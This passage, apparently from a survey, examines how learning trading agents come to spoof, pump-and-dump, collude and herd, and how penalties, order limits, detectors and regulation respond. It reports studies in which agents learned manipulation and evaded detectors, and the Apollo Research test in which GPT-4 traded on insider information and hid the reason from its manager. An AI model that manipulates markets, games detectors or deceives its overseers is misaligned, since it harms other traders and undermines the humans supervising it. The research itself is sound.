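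### How manipulation can pay

Spoofing works because traders read the order book. If V_b is the number of shares waiting at the bid and V_a the number at the ask, the book's imbalance is

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to measure the orders that follow an imbalance in the order book. Aggressive buy orders for Apple arrived 0.525 times a second when the imbalance, ω, was above 1/3, and 0.060 times a second when it was below −1/3. The orders were smaller when ω was high, but they still added up to nearly four times as many shares.

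A trader with shares to sell therefore benefits from the appearance of strong demand, which a large buy order creates. The data do not prove that a fake order would have the same effect, because real demand could cause both the imbalance in the order book and the purchases that follow it.

While exploring, an agent can post a large buy order, sell while that order is waiting, and then cancel it. If the sale is profitable, training makes each of these actions more probable in similar states. An honest trader might take any of these actions, and a reward for profit does not distinguish the manipulative sequence from a change of mind.

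An agent can also profit from moving the price with real trades. Suppose buying 1,000 shares raises the price by one cent, and each trade takes place halfway between the price before it and the price after it. An agent that buys 1,000 shares ten times, starting at €50.00, pays an average of €50.05 per share and raises the price to €50.10. If market impact is proportional to size, selling all 10,000 shares in one block also earns an average of €50.05 per share, so the agent gains nothing. If impact grows with the square root of size, the block lowers the price by only 3.2 cents. The agent then sells at about €50.084 per share and makes roughly €340 before trading costs.

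### Experiments before 2025

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, asked when spoofing is the best choice for a trader who already knows how to do it. In their model, a trader moves around a small grid by buying and selling two contracts. A blocked cell represents a contract that is hard to trade, and a spoofing action moves the block. Most actions give a reward of −1, and reaching the target cell gives a reward of 1. They calculated the best policy instead of observing what an agent learned by trial and error. Spoofing was among the best actions in most states because it shortened the route, in one case from four moves to two.

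In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) built a program that could only buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 points in a simulated market with 900 other traders. He gave it no manipulative actions. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable sequence of actions over 15 million simulated markets, keeping the best sequences and recombining them with random changes. In the winning sequence, the program bought heavily at the start, other traders followed the rising price and pushed it up further, and the program then sold to them at a profit.

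Mizuta aimed to show only that this could happen, and his evidence supports no stronger claim. He ran the full search once, with the other traders using the same random numbers throughout, so the program found a sequence for one market instead of a general policy. The other traders could also give up to 100 times as much weight to past price movements as to the share's underlying value, which made them easy to influence.

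In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a Q-learning agent in a market with about a thousand simulated traders, ten of whom tried to predict prices from the order book. The agent could buy immediately, post a buy order slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel its orders, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its realised profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

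The agent learned to buy shares, post large buy orders that raised the price, sell the shares, and cancel the orders. Depending on the size of those orders, it earned between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, compared with $517 for an honest strategy that Byrd wrote by hand. A detector trained to recognise spoofing scored its behaviour at an average of 0.755 out of 1. Nobody had rewarded the agent for spoofing, although Byrd had first checked that the actions available to it were sufficient for profitable spoofing.

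Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas reached a more general result by analysing the best policy instead of training a particular algorithm. Their market maker maximises wealth minus a penalty for holding inventory. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, the best policy included spoofing over some range of penalties. Weaker penalties made spoofing more frequent, so a designer who relaxes the penalty to raise profit could also make spoofing worthwhile. The result assumes that the market maker's own orders can shift the balance between buy and sell orders in the book.

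*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Megan Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

### Newer experiments on price manipulation

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested the kind of round trip in the €340 example. Their agent had 21 steps to trade and had to finish with no shares. The price impact of its trades grew much more slowly than their size. After 500 simulated training episodes, the agent bought gradually for 20 steps and sold everything in the last step.

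The agent was compared with a conventional method that used the correct formula for market impact but had to estimate its parameters. At medium volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit, while the conventional method lost money when it had 500 past orders to learn from. With 5,000 orders and low volatility, the conventional method did better than the agent.

Two details weaken the case that the agent would do this in a real market. No method made a statistically significant profit in the high-volatility setting, which the researchers based on Microsoft's share price. The medium-volatility setting was less than a fifth as volatile.

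The reward is also odd. The paper gives it as

r_t = S_t·v_t − κ·v_t²

where S_t is the price, v_t is the number of shares traded (positive for a purchase) and κ is the strength of temporary impact. This counts the price of each purchase as income. The agent therefore has a reason to buy even if its purchases do not move the price, and the rule that it must end with no shares forces the final sale. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first. They attribute the direction of trading to the form of the reward. Either direction can be profitable in their market, but it is unclear how much of the pattern the agent learned from price impact.

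Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, simulated one large investor and 20,000 small ones who tended to follow recent price changes. An evolutionary algorithm trained the large investor's neural network on its portfolio return over 2,000 trading days. The network learned a cycle of about 222 days in which it bought shares, pushed the price up, sold slowly and waited. Its return averaged 37.7% over 20 runs, or about 4% a year.

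Part of this manipulation was built into the simulator, which let the investor wash trade and raised the price when it did. But the cycles did not depend on this price effect. When the researchers removed it, the trained investor's average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%.

In a simplified mathematical version of the market, sustained cycles required square-root impact and at least about a twentieth of the capital used in the main experiment. The investor could still trade profitably with less capital. The word "necessary" in the paper's title applies to sustained cycles in this model, not to manipulation in general, because Mizuta's program found a pump-and-dump without an assumed square-root law.

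Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained a "manipulator" on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They gave it a bonus for turnover:

κ_turn × |e_t − e_(t−1)|

where e_t is the share of its capital invested at time t and κ_turn sets the size of the bonus. The agent learned to trade often because its reward paid it to. It could not move prices or post orders in a book, so the experiment does not test whether an agent discovers manipulation.

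Aldridge and colleagues found that the manipulator had fewer but longer periods of stress than other agents. "Stress" means hourly losses of more than 2% in the agent's own strategy, not disruption in the market. The researchers based their findings on one training run per configuration and a visual inspection of charts. They describe the results as motivation for further tests.

| Study | What the designers supplied | What training or search added |
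|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Spoofing as a ready-made action | When to use it |
| Mizuta | Buying, selling and waiting; trend-following traders | A pump-and-dump |
| Byrd | Large orders and cancellations; traders who react to the book | The spoofing sequence |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Slow-growing impact, a forced final sale and a reward that favours buying first | The size and timing of trades |
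| Zhou and colleagues | Square-root impact; wash trading as an option | Repeated cycles of buying and selling |
| Aldridge and colleagues | A bonus for turnover | When to trade |

### When manipulation appears, and why a backtest hides it

Manipulation pays only if the market responds to the agent. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) estimated how prices followed order-book imbalance for five Nasdaq stocks on one day in 2012. The relationship was at least ten times as strong for Intel and Microsoft, whose spreads were usually one cent, as for Apple, Amazon and Google, whose spreads were wider. An agent would therefore have had less to gain from a fake order in the stocks with wider spreads.

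The size of the waiting orders also matters. In Byrd's market, raising it from 750 to 1,500 shares increased the agent's daily profit from about $24,000 to $121,000. Larger orders earned less, perhaps because some were filled by accident. The agent must also be able to learn the effect despite random price movements, and its reward must not include a penalty large enough to cancel the gain.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from earlier simulations that spoofing by agents "arises often". Those simulations show that spoofing can arise, but not how often it would in other markets, because researchers usually chose markets in which manipulation was possible.

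Training on fixed historical prices removes the first of these conditions, because a fake order cannot attract buyers. When Mizuta repeated his search with fixed prices, the program simply bought shares when they were priced below their underlying value.

This protects a firm less than it seems to. If an agent cannot learn manipulation in a backtest, the backtest also cannot show whether the agent will manipulate the market if it continues to learn from live trading. Posting and cancelling an order also has no effect on recorded prices, so if cancellations are free, training gives the agent no reason to avoid them. The agent may then trade live in a pattern that misleads other people, even though that pattern earned it nothing in training.

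To teach its agent to hide a large sale, the pension fund's broker needs a simulator in which other traders respond to the agent's orders. However, the agent can also learn to deceive those simulated traders. The broker should still use the simulator, but check the results for manipulation before the agent trades with real money.

### Penalties for manipulation

When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of a spoofing action from 1 to 4.53 in the grid model, spoofing disappeared from the best policy. It remained when they made its effect on the market less reliable. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) likewise found that a trader relies less on spoofing as the fine increases.

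The grid model charges the trader for every manipulative action, detected or not. Real fines are only occasional, so they would have to be much larger to have the same effect. Even then, an agent could still learn to manipulate where detection is unlikely.

Byrd instead reduced the reward according to his detector's score. When the agent closed a profitable position, it received

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

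where Θ is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the last 20 actions were spoofing. A high score can still leave spoofing worthwhile. Byrd's hand-written spoofing strategy earned $48,627 a day and the honest one $517. If all of that profit were subject to the same score, the score would have to exceed 0.989 before honesty paid more.

### Restrictions on orders

Byrd also trained an agent that could only buy immediately, sell its shares or do nothing. It earned about $405 a day, and the detector's score was practically zero. The agent could not spoof because it could not place waiting orders, but that restriction also rules out much legitimate trading. Byrd did not test an agent that could post orders but not cancel them, so the result does not show what banning only cancellations would achieve.

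Nandi and colleagues measured the effect of milder restrictions on a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a market maker. Their system limited the size of waiting orders and the number of prices at which the model could post them, and it rejected orders that would trade against the model's own. These restrictions reduced the amount that the model both bought and sold by about 15%. Most rejections occurred because the model exceeded the limit on the number of prices while carrying out a legitimate task.

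An agent with these restrictions could still learn to manipulate prices by trading. Mizuta's program never cancelled an order, and Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent made only real purchases and sales. The rule against buy orders prevents the pension fund's broker from creating fake demand or making round trips. A market maker cannot follow that rule because it has to quote on both sides and keep changing its quotes.

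### Detectors in training

Byrd used his detector both to reduce rewards, as above, and to make suspicious actions less likely when the agent chose what to do. The table compares average daily results in dollars. The unrestricted agent's profit is for orders of 2,500 shares.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result for most traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, written by hand | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
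| Unable to post or cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Reduced rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two agents remained profitable without learning to spoof. Their detector scores support this, but traders who read the order book still lost about 50 times as much to these agents as to the honest strategy. The agents may have traded honestly on a larger scale, or manipulated prices in ways the detector did not recognise. Byrd defines spoofing by the detector's score, so the results cannot show which explanation is correct. He acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

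The second method also mishandles losses. It multiplies an action's estimated value by 1 − Θ before turning the values into probabilities. This makes a suspicious action less likely if its value is positive, but more likely if its value is negative, because multiplying shrinks the expected loss. Subtracting a penalty from the value would avoid this.

Any detector used in training becomes part of the objective, so the agent has an incentive to find manipulation that the detector misses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a 2020 study by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which spoofing strategies adapted to evade a series of improving detectors. The detectors still helped, because evading them made the spoofing less effective.

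Nandi and colleagues ran automated searches and found profitable order patterns that their fixed rules missed. A learned detector caught all 2,400 test sessions with these patterns, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. A firm that used it would have to investigate many innocent sessions or accept missing some manipulation.

Detectors can also estimate an order's likely effect on the price instead of matching the order to known examples. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) trains a network to predict price movements from the size and position of new orders on cryptocurrency exchanges. This might help detect unfamiliar strategies, although a large honest order can also move the price.

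A firm should use more than one of these remedies. Order restrictions are the most dependable for the behaviour they cover, and the firm can use a detector to look for other manipulation. It should also keep at least one detector out of training, because a low score is weak evidence of good behaviour if the agent learned to produce it.

### Is it enough to state the prohibition?

Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model can read a rulebook. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether this is enough to make it follow the rules. The researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at an invented firm whose management disapproved of insider trading (trading on important information that the public does not have). The model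 then received a tip about an unannounced merger while under pressure to improve poor results.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Stronger instructions against insider trading made such trades less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers designed the scenario to pressure the model, so the rate does not predict how often a model would do this on an ordinary trading desk.

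In 2025, Apollo researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B in the scenario for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, and the model also produced deceptive reports. In a related 2024 test, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, researchers at the Bank of Italy asked models to act as the head of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to repay its debts. The models differed widely in how willing they were to do it.

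In a more recent and milder test, Nandi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when it acted as a market maker without order restrictions. Adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. These trades occurred when a new order crossed one of the model's own waiting orders, so they look more like carelessness than attempted manipulation. When the researchers asked the model to devise strategies that would evade surveillance, it refused in all 240 rounds.

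Stating a prohibition can help, but it does not work like a hard constraint. Blocking orders that would trade against the model's own orders reduced self-trades to zero.

### Intent, and who is responsible

EU law depends less on intent than US law does. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which expressly covers algorithmic strategies, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A trader may have a defence if the order had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Intent matters more in criminal cases because a separate 2014 directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional.

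If an agent's fake buy order misleads the market, an EU regulator can pursue the broker without proving that anyone planned it. Deciding which individual is responsible can be harder, because the regulation applies to people who take part in the firm's decision, and there may be nobody who decided to post that order.

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd notes that, according to guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. He suggests that if an agent learns to spoof by accident, this might therefore not be a violation. The firm could still be liable under the Commission's broader anti-manipulation rule, Rule 180.1, which covers recklessness.

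Securities law raises a similar problem because the SEC's Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, a culpable state of mind. Joseph Hall (2026) argues in *Agentic AI And Securities Law* that the rule was written with human defendants in mind, and that scienter is harder to analyse when an autonomous system is optimising an objective. In a later article, Hall (2026) adds that securities laws often assume an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control.

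Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who argues that US law may hold nobody responsible if an agent manipulates a market without its builder intending it. This gap applies to offences that require intent, but regulators can also act against brokers and futures firms for inadequate supervision. The gap narrows once a firm knows what its agent is doing, because a broker that sees repeated spoofing alerts and leaves the agent running cannot easily claim that the strategy was an accident.

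## Collusion and herding among separately trained agents

Several agents can profit at the market's expense by holding back from competing with each other. Unlike spoofing, this does not require deceiving other traders. Each agent serves its own firm's profit goal, but together the firms get a result that competition law forbids them to agree on. A reward for profit does not reflect this because it does not account for competitors or the quality of market prices.

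### How restraint can pay

Suppose agents A and B, at different firms, both discover that a share trading at €50.00 is worth €51.20. Each decides how many shares to buy, and both pay the same price, which rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares they buy in total. The true value then becomes public, and a similar opportunity appears in the next round. The table shows agent A's profit per round.

| | B buys 30,000 | B buys 40,000 |
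|---|---|---|
| **A buys 30,000** | €18,000 | €15,000 |
| **A buys 40,000** | €20,000 | €16,000 |

In a single round, A and B each do better by buying 40,000 shares, whatever the other does. Each therefore earns €16,000 when they compete, although each would earn €18,000 if both bought 30,000. Buying fewer shares also makes the price less informative, because it moves only 60 cents towards the true value instead of 80.

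When the rounds repeat, A can make its orders depend on the past. It cannot see B's orders, but it can see the price. Suppose both agents buy 30,000 shares unless the price rises above €50.65, in which case they buy 40,000 for the next two rounds. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. An agent that breaks the pattern gains €2,000 once and then loses €2,000 in each of two rounds. If the punishment lasted forever, restraint would pay whenever

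2,000 ≤ 2,000 × γ/(1 − γ)

which means a discount factor γ of at least 0.5. Designers often set γ at 0.99 for reasons that have nothing to do with competitors.

Jonathan Hall explains collusion among agents in the same way. Agents can collude without intending to, because in a game with many rounds and several players, the strategy with the highest reward is often to cooperate until something triggers a different response.

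### Two routes to a cartel's profit

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading agents find such strategies by themselves in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024). Their market builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed traders know something about a share's value, other people trade at random, and a market maker who sees only the total order sets the price. In their version, the informed traders are Q-learning agents.

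According to Hall, these agents earned almost as much as a full cartel in some settings, although nobody had primed them to collude. Their behaviour made prices less informative and the market less liquid, which made it harder for others to trade without moving the price. How the agents reached those profits depended on noise, the random trading around them.

With little noise, the agents learned price-trigger strategies. The two-agent example shows why these strategies need a quiet market. If random orders typically move the price by 2.5 cents, the price passes €50.65 in about 2% of rounds when both agents hold back, and in about 98% when one of them buys 40,000. Breaking the pattern then costs an agent about €3,650 in expected punishment, which outweighs the €2,000 gain. If random orders typically move the price by 50 cents, the percentages become 46% and 54%. An agent can then infer little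 from the price about what the other did, and the expected punishment falls to about €170.

In noisy markets, the agents instead learned to trade too cautiously. Q-learning can produce this bias because it collects little evidence about actions that look bad. With price noise of 50 cents, the profit on a 40,000-share order typically varies by €20,000, far more than the €2,000 difference in profit between the two order sizes. If bad luck lowers the estimated value of the large order, the agent stops placing it except when exploring, so the estimate stays low. If good luck raises the estimate, the agent keeps placing the order until experience corrects the mistake. The small order is less affected because its profit varies less. Agents that learn by the same method can therefore share a bias towards small orders and all profit from it.

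Price-trigger strategies and shared caution look the same in a profit report, but they have different causes. A price-trigger strategy can be the best policy for the stated reward, given how the other agents behave, so the fault is in the objective. Shared caution is a learning error. If B never retaliates, A could earn €20,000 instead of €18,000 by buying more, so a better learning method would raise A's profit and restore some competition.

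A firm can use a simulator to try to distinguish a learned trigger strategy from shared caution, by making a competing agent buy 40,000 shares for one round. If the firm's own agent responds with larger orders for a while and then returns to small ones, it has probably learned a trigger strategy. If its orders do not change, shared caution is the more likely explanation.

### Would it happen outside a simulation?

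Critics usually object that experiments like this use simple learners, train them for a very long time, and populate the market with only a few agents, all alike.

The objection about simple learners applies more strongly to shared caution than to price triggers. A more capable method might avoid shared caution, but it should also be better at finding profitable strategies such as price triggers.

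The training-time objection is weaker when rounds are short. A million daily rounds would take 4,000 years of trading, but an agent that decides every second gets through a million rounds in about 46 six-hour days. Firms also train in simulators, which can run rounds much faster than live trading. However, restraint learned in a simulator may not last once the agent trades against another firm's agent. A price trigger works only if both agents hold back at about the same level and respond to about the same price. Separately trained agents have no obvious way to arrive at matching rules unless they keep learning once they trade live. Shared caution may be the more likely problem among these agents because it doesn't require matching rules, and each agent can learn it alone as long as both firms use similar methods.

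Restraint is harder to sustain with more agents, but still possible. Suppose ten agents share the opportunity in the example and each can choose any order size. If they act as a cartel, each earns €3,600 a round. An agent that breaks away earns €10,890 in that round, but if the others compete from then on, each agent earns about €1,190 a round afterwards. Restraint then requires a γ of at least 0.75, compared with 0.53 for two agents that can also choose any order size. A γ of 0.99 is well above both thresholds, but in practice ten agents would also have to learn the same pattern at the same time, which seems much less likely than two doing so.

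These are reasons to expect less collusion in real markets than in small simulations. They do not show that a firm can ignore the risk, especially in a thinly traded security where only two or three agents compete.

### Planning agents and trend followers

Dou and Goldstein have since studied agents that plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports their finding that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

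An invented example shows how coordination could raise agents' profits. Two agents each buy 5,000 shares of a stock priced at €50.00, which raises the price by ten cents. Trend followers respond by buying 2,000 shares for every cent of the rise, or 20,000 in total, while the agents sell their 10,000. The net purchases of 10,000 shares raise the price by another ten cents. The agents bought at €50.10 and sell at €50.20, so each makes €500. An agent acting alone would make only €250, because its smaller purchase leads trend followers to buy less.

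This is the pump-and-dump from the manipulation experiments, carried out by two agents. An agent has a reason to start only if it plans far enough ahead to account for the later sale, because its first purchase costs more than the shares are worth.

In this case, each agent's purchase raises the other's profit, so they gain by trading more, whereas in the collusion example each agent's order reduces the other's profit, so they gain by trading less. A regulator who looked only for suspiciously small orders would miss this pattern. The strategy depends on the trend followers, as Mizuta's pump-and-dump did, and fails if they learn to ignore short-lived price rises.

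### Why similar agents sell together

Agents with similar objectives, data and limits tend to make the same trade at the same time, even if they don't coordinate or respond to each other. When they herd in this way, their combined orders can move the price far more than the original news did.

Loss limits alone can produce herding. Suppose ten firms each hold 10,000 shares, and each firm's agent sells all of them once the price falls to a set level. Selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by one cent. Bad news lowers the price from €50.00 to €49.50.

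| The ten firms' selling levels | Firms that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| All at €49.50 | 10 | €48.50 |
| Five cents apart, starting at €49.50 | 10 | €48.50 |
| Twenty cents apart, starting at €49.50 | 1 | €49.40 |

Small differences between the firms' levels do not prevent a chain of sales. One firm's sale lowers the price by ten cents, so if the levels are only five cents apart, each sale triggers the next. The chain stops when the gap between levels is larger than the price drop from a single sale. Every agent in the table has obeyed its own mandate, so a supervisor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

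Herding of this kind predates AI. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. Market intelligence suggests that some of these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields when they reduced their positions, although the effect on other markets was limited. The report warns that in a severe stress, such selling could amplify price moves and strain the banks that finance the funds.

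### Hall's argument about deep trading agents

In his 2024 speech, Hall asked whether neural networks would make this worse. He called his argument a thought experiment about future "deep trading agents", which choose and execute their own strategies, and said he had not seen these risks in the market at the time. He imagined two such agents, Val and Flo.

Val compares prices with its estimate of fair value. If it outperforms people, investors move their money to it and its human competitors leave. Prices become more accurate, but the market loses the variety that comes from many people with limited and different knowledge. As more money follows the same strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks, so firms borrow more to maintain their returns, which leaves them more exposed when conditions change. Hall, who joined the markets in the mid-1990s, saw the same sequence then. Firms hired mathematicians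 to copy the success of the hedge fund LTCM, and crises in Asia and Russia later caused LTCM to collapse.

He acknowledges that Val and its successors could be as varied as people if they used different data, settings and time horizons. His intuition is that AI will make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later, because once firms agree on the best design and can feed it all the readable data, nobody will have a financial reason to fund an alternative.

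That last step is open to doubt. When most traders follow one strategy, its profits fall, and a firm that does something else may earn more. This gives firms some reason to differ, but whether that reason is strong enough depends on how long an unusual strategy takes to become profitable, because its investors may lose patience first.

Flo predicts what other traders will do, including those forced to sell by rules or losses. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val but creates opportunities for Flo. Hall worries that Flo could learn that unstable markets bring the largest profits and amplify a shock when one arrives, though it would show no sign of this on ordinary days. Agents that learn alongside each other could also develop signals that people cannot interpret, or influence what the others learn (opponent shaping).

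### How Hall would train and test them

Hall proposes safeguards at several stages:

- **Training:** Firms should train agents extensively, including on inputs chosen to make them fail, and build the regulatory rule book into the process. He takes some hope from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, which trained a language model to assess its own answers against a written set of principles. Regulators or exchanges could require firms to use their rules in this way.
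- **Testing:** Agents should trade against other agents in an isolated simulator. Stress tests should measure how an agent reacts to a shock as well as whether it survives, and look for any tendency to amplify it.
- **Monitoring:** Firms should repeat the tests, because an agent that keeps learning may forget a rule or change under the influence of other agents. Managers should watch for erratic behaviour.

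Adversarial tests matter because a neural network may not respond smoothly to changes in its inputs. An agent that behaves well when the price falls by 5% or 10% could still behave strangely at 7%, so testing a few standard scenarios is not enough.

Hall's proposal that every agent have stop-loss limits can work against his own aims because, as he notes, similar stop-loss practices can cause a wave of selling. If regulators set those limits at a common level, they would create the situation in the first row of the herding table. Firms can reduce the danger by choosing different levels and selling gradually, though each firm then risks a larger loss.

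The simulator poses a similar problem. Testing an agent there shows how it treats its competitors, but training it there against copies of itself may teach it to collude with them. Firms should therefore keep some opponents out of training. Hall also suggests that managers fine-tune an agent by having people choose between its proposed behaviours, but he warns that this produces a reward function that nobody knows. The method is also weak against collusion, because a person who sees one order of 30,000 shares cannot tell that it is part of a pattern.

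### The official view since then

Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but named herding as a possible one. By April 2026 the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding, and that the Bank rejected the committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened.

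In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking forum in June that the financial system was likely to become more autonomous, with AI agents devising and executing trading strategies. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* quotes her warning that agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift. She added that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. The Bank had for years called existing rules sufficient, but she said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". One measure under consideration was a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch.

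Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Five days later, US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr listed concerns including herd-like trading, manipulation by self-learning algorithms and collusion, CNA reported in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

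The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), however, the agents in the Bank's latest survey mostly support decisions that people make and carry out.

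### Can one firm's objective include the whole market?

In principle, a designer could charge an agent for the harm its sales do to others. In the herding example, one firm's sale lowers the price by ten cents and takes €9,000 off the value of the other nine firms' shares. An agent that counted this cost would receive

r′ = r − b·q·H

where r is its ordinary reward, b is the price impact per share, q is the number of shares it sells and H is the number that the other firms hold.

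A firm does not know H, because its competitors keep their positions secret. Even if it knew H, it would bear the full cost of holding back and achieve little. If one firm in the example refused to sell, the price would end at €48.60 instead of €48.50, and that firm would still hold its shares in a falling market. The reward could also lead a firm to breach its duty to a client. The pension fund's broker has to seek the best result for the fund and cannot accept a worse one to protect others.

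A firm has more control over collusion because it can change its own agent's behaviour without knowing anyone's positions. It can test for price triggers, hide past prices that the agent does not need, or lower γ where the task does not require planning. However, an agent that cannot see past prices may miss useful signals. The firm also gives up profit, at least €2,000 a round in the example, so a profit-maximising desk is unlikely to make these changes unless its mandate or a regulator requires them.

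A regulator can act on risks that no single firm sees by testing several firms' agents together, comparing their loss limits and collecting reports of near misses. Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses.

A market-wide halt helps against a chain of sales only if the chain takes time. When the ten firms' selling levels are five cents apart, a halt at €49.20 stops trading after three firms have sold. The price has already reached the selling levels of four more, which will sell when the market reopens unless new buyers have arrived or people have changed the instructions. If all ten sell at the same instant, the halt comes too late. A halt at a known price can also bring sales forward, because an agent that expects to be locked into its position has a reason to sell just before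 the halt.

Trading halts don't stop collusion, which makes prices slightly worse on ordinary days without setting off any alarms. To detect it, a regulator would have to compare several firms' orders over many rounds and estimate what the firms would have traded if they were competing. That estimate is difficult in a noisy market. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation, agents in such a market earned more than they would have under competition, without using triggers or retaliation.

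## Inferring the objective from behaviour and feedback

A designer writes the formula for every reward discussed so far. A firm can also infer a reward from evidence of what it wants, such as its traders' past orders, its managers' choices between proposed trades, or the text of the mandate. This could capture goals that nobody thought to write down. But the evidence usually fits more than one objective, so the firm has to make assumptions to choose between them.

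### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour was sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy under a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 and argued that a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a reward is easier to transfer to a new environment than a copy of someone's actions. Bacoyannis and colleagues call the approach "very promising" because J.P. Morgan has a massive history of human and algorithmic trading to learn from.

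Suppose the broker reviews 50 orders like the pension fund's. For each order, its trader could have used either of the earlier schedules, the slow A or the faster B, which costs more on average but carries less risk. The trader always chose B. The table shows four rewards that fit this record, and what each would lead an agent to do on a calm day, when the standard deviation of each schedule's cost is 60% lower.

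| Possible reward | Choice on a calm day |
|---|---|
| Low cost, with risk aversion a = 0.02 | A |
| Low cost, with risk aversion a = 0.2 | B |
| A bonus for finishing early | B |
| Zero, whatever happens | Either |

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the last row as a real difficulty, since every policy is optimal when nothing earns a reward. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged, so there are infinitely many candidate rewards.

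A more varied record can rule out more of the possible rewards. If the trader had chosen A on calm days, the second and third rewards would no longer fit. The 2026 review cites a proof that an inferred reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified, if the record covers environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways.

Otherwise, the analyst has to select a reward by convention. Maximum-entropy methods choose one that explains the record while leaving the policy as random as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the analyst fix the reward for one action, for example by setting the reward for waiting to zero. These conventions produce a single reward, but it is not necessarily what the trader wanted.

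Many methods also assume that the trader acted almost optimally. Halperin and colleagues consider this "hardly appropriate in finance", where a strategy can only be optimal relative to some benchmark.

### Prohibitions that nobody was tempted to break

A record of good behaviour says little about a ban unless breaking it would have paid. To see how little, suppose a trader who has no objection to fake orders posts one with probability

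1 / (1 + e^(−βg))

where g is the order's expected profit and β, here 0.01 per euro, measures how reliably the trader picks the more profitable action. A trader who respects the ban never posts one.

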